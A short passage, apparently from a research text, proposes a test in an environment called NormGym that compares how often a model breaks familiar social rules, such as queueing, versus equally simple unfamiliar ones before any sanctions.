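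NormGym could provide another test if half its communities followed familiar rules, such as queueing in a straight line, and the other half followed equally simple but unfamiliar ones. If a model broke the familiar rules less often than the unfamiliar ones before seeing any sanctions, it would be using conventions it already shared with people.
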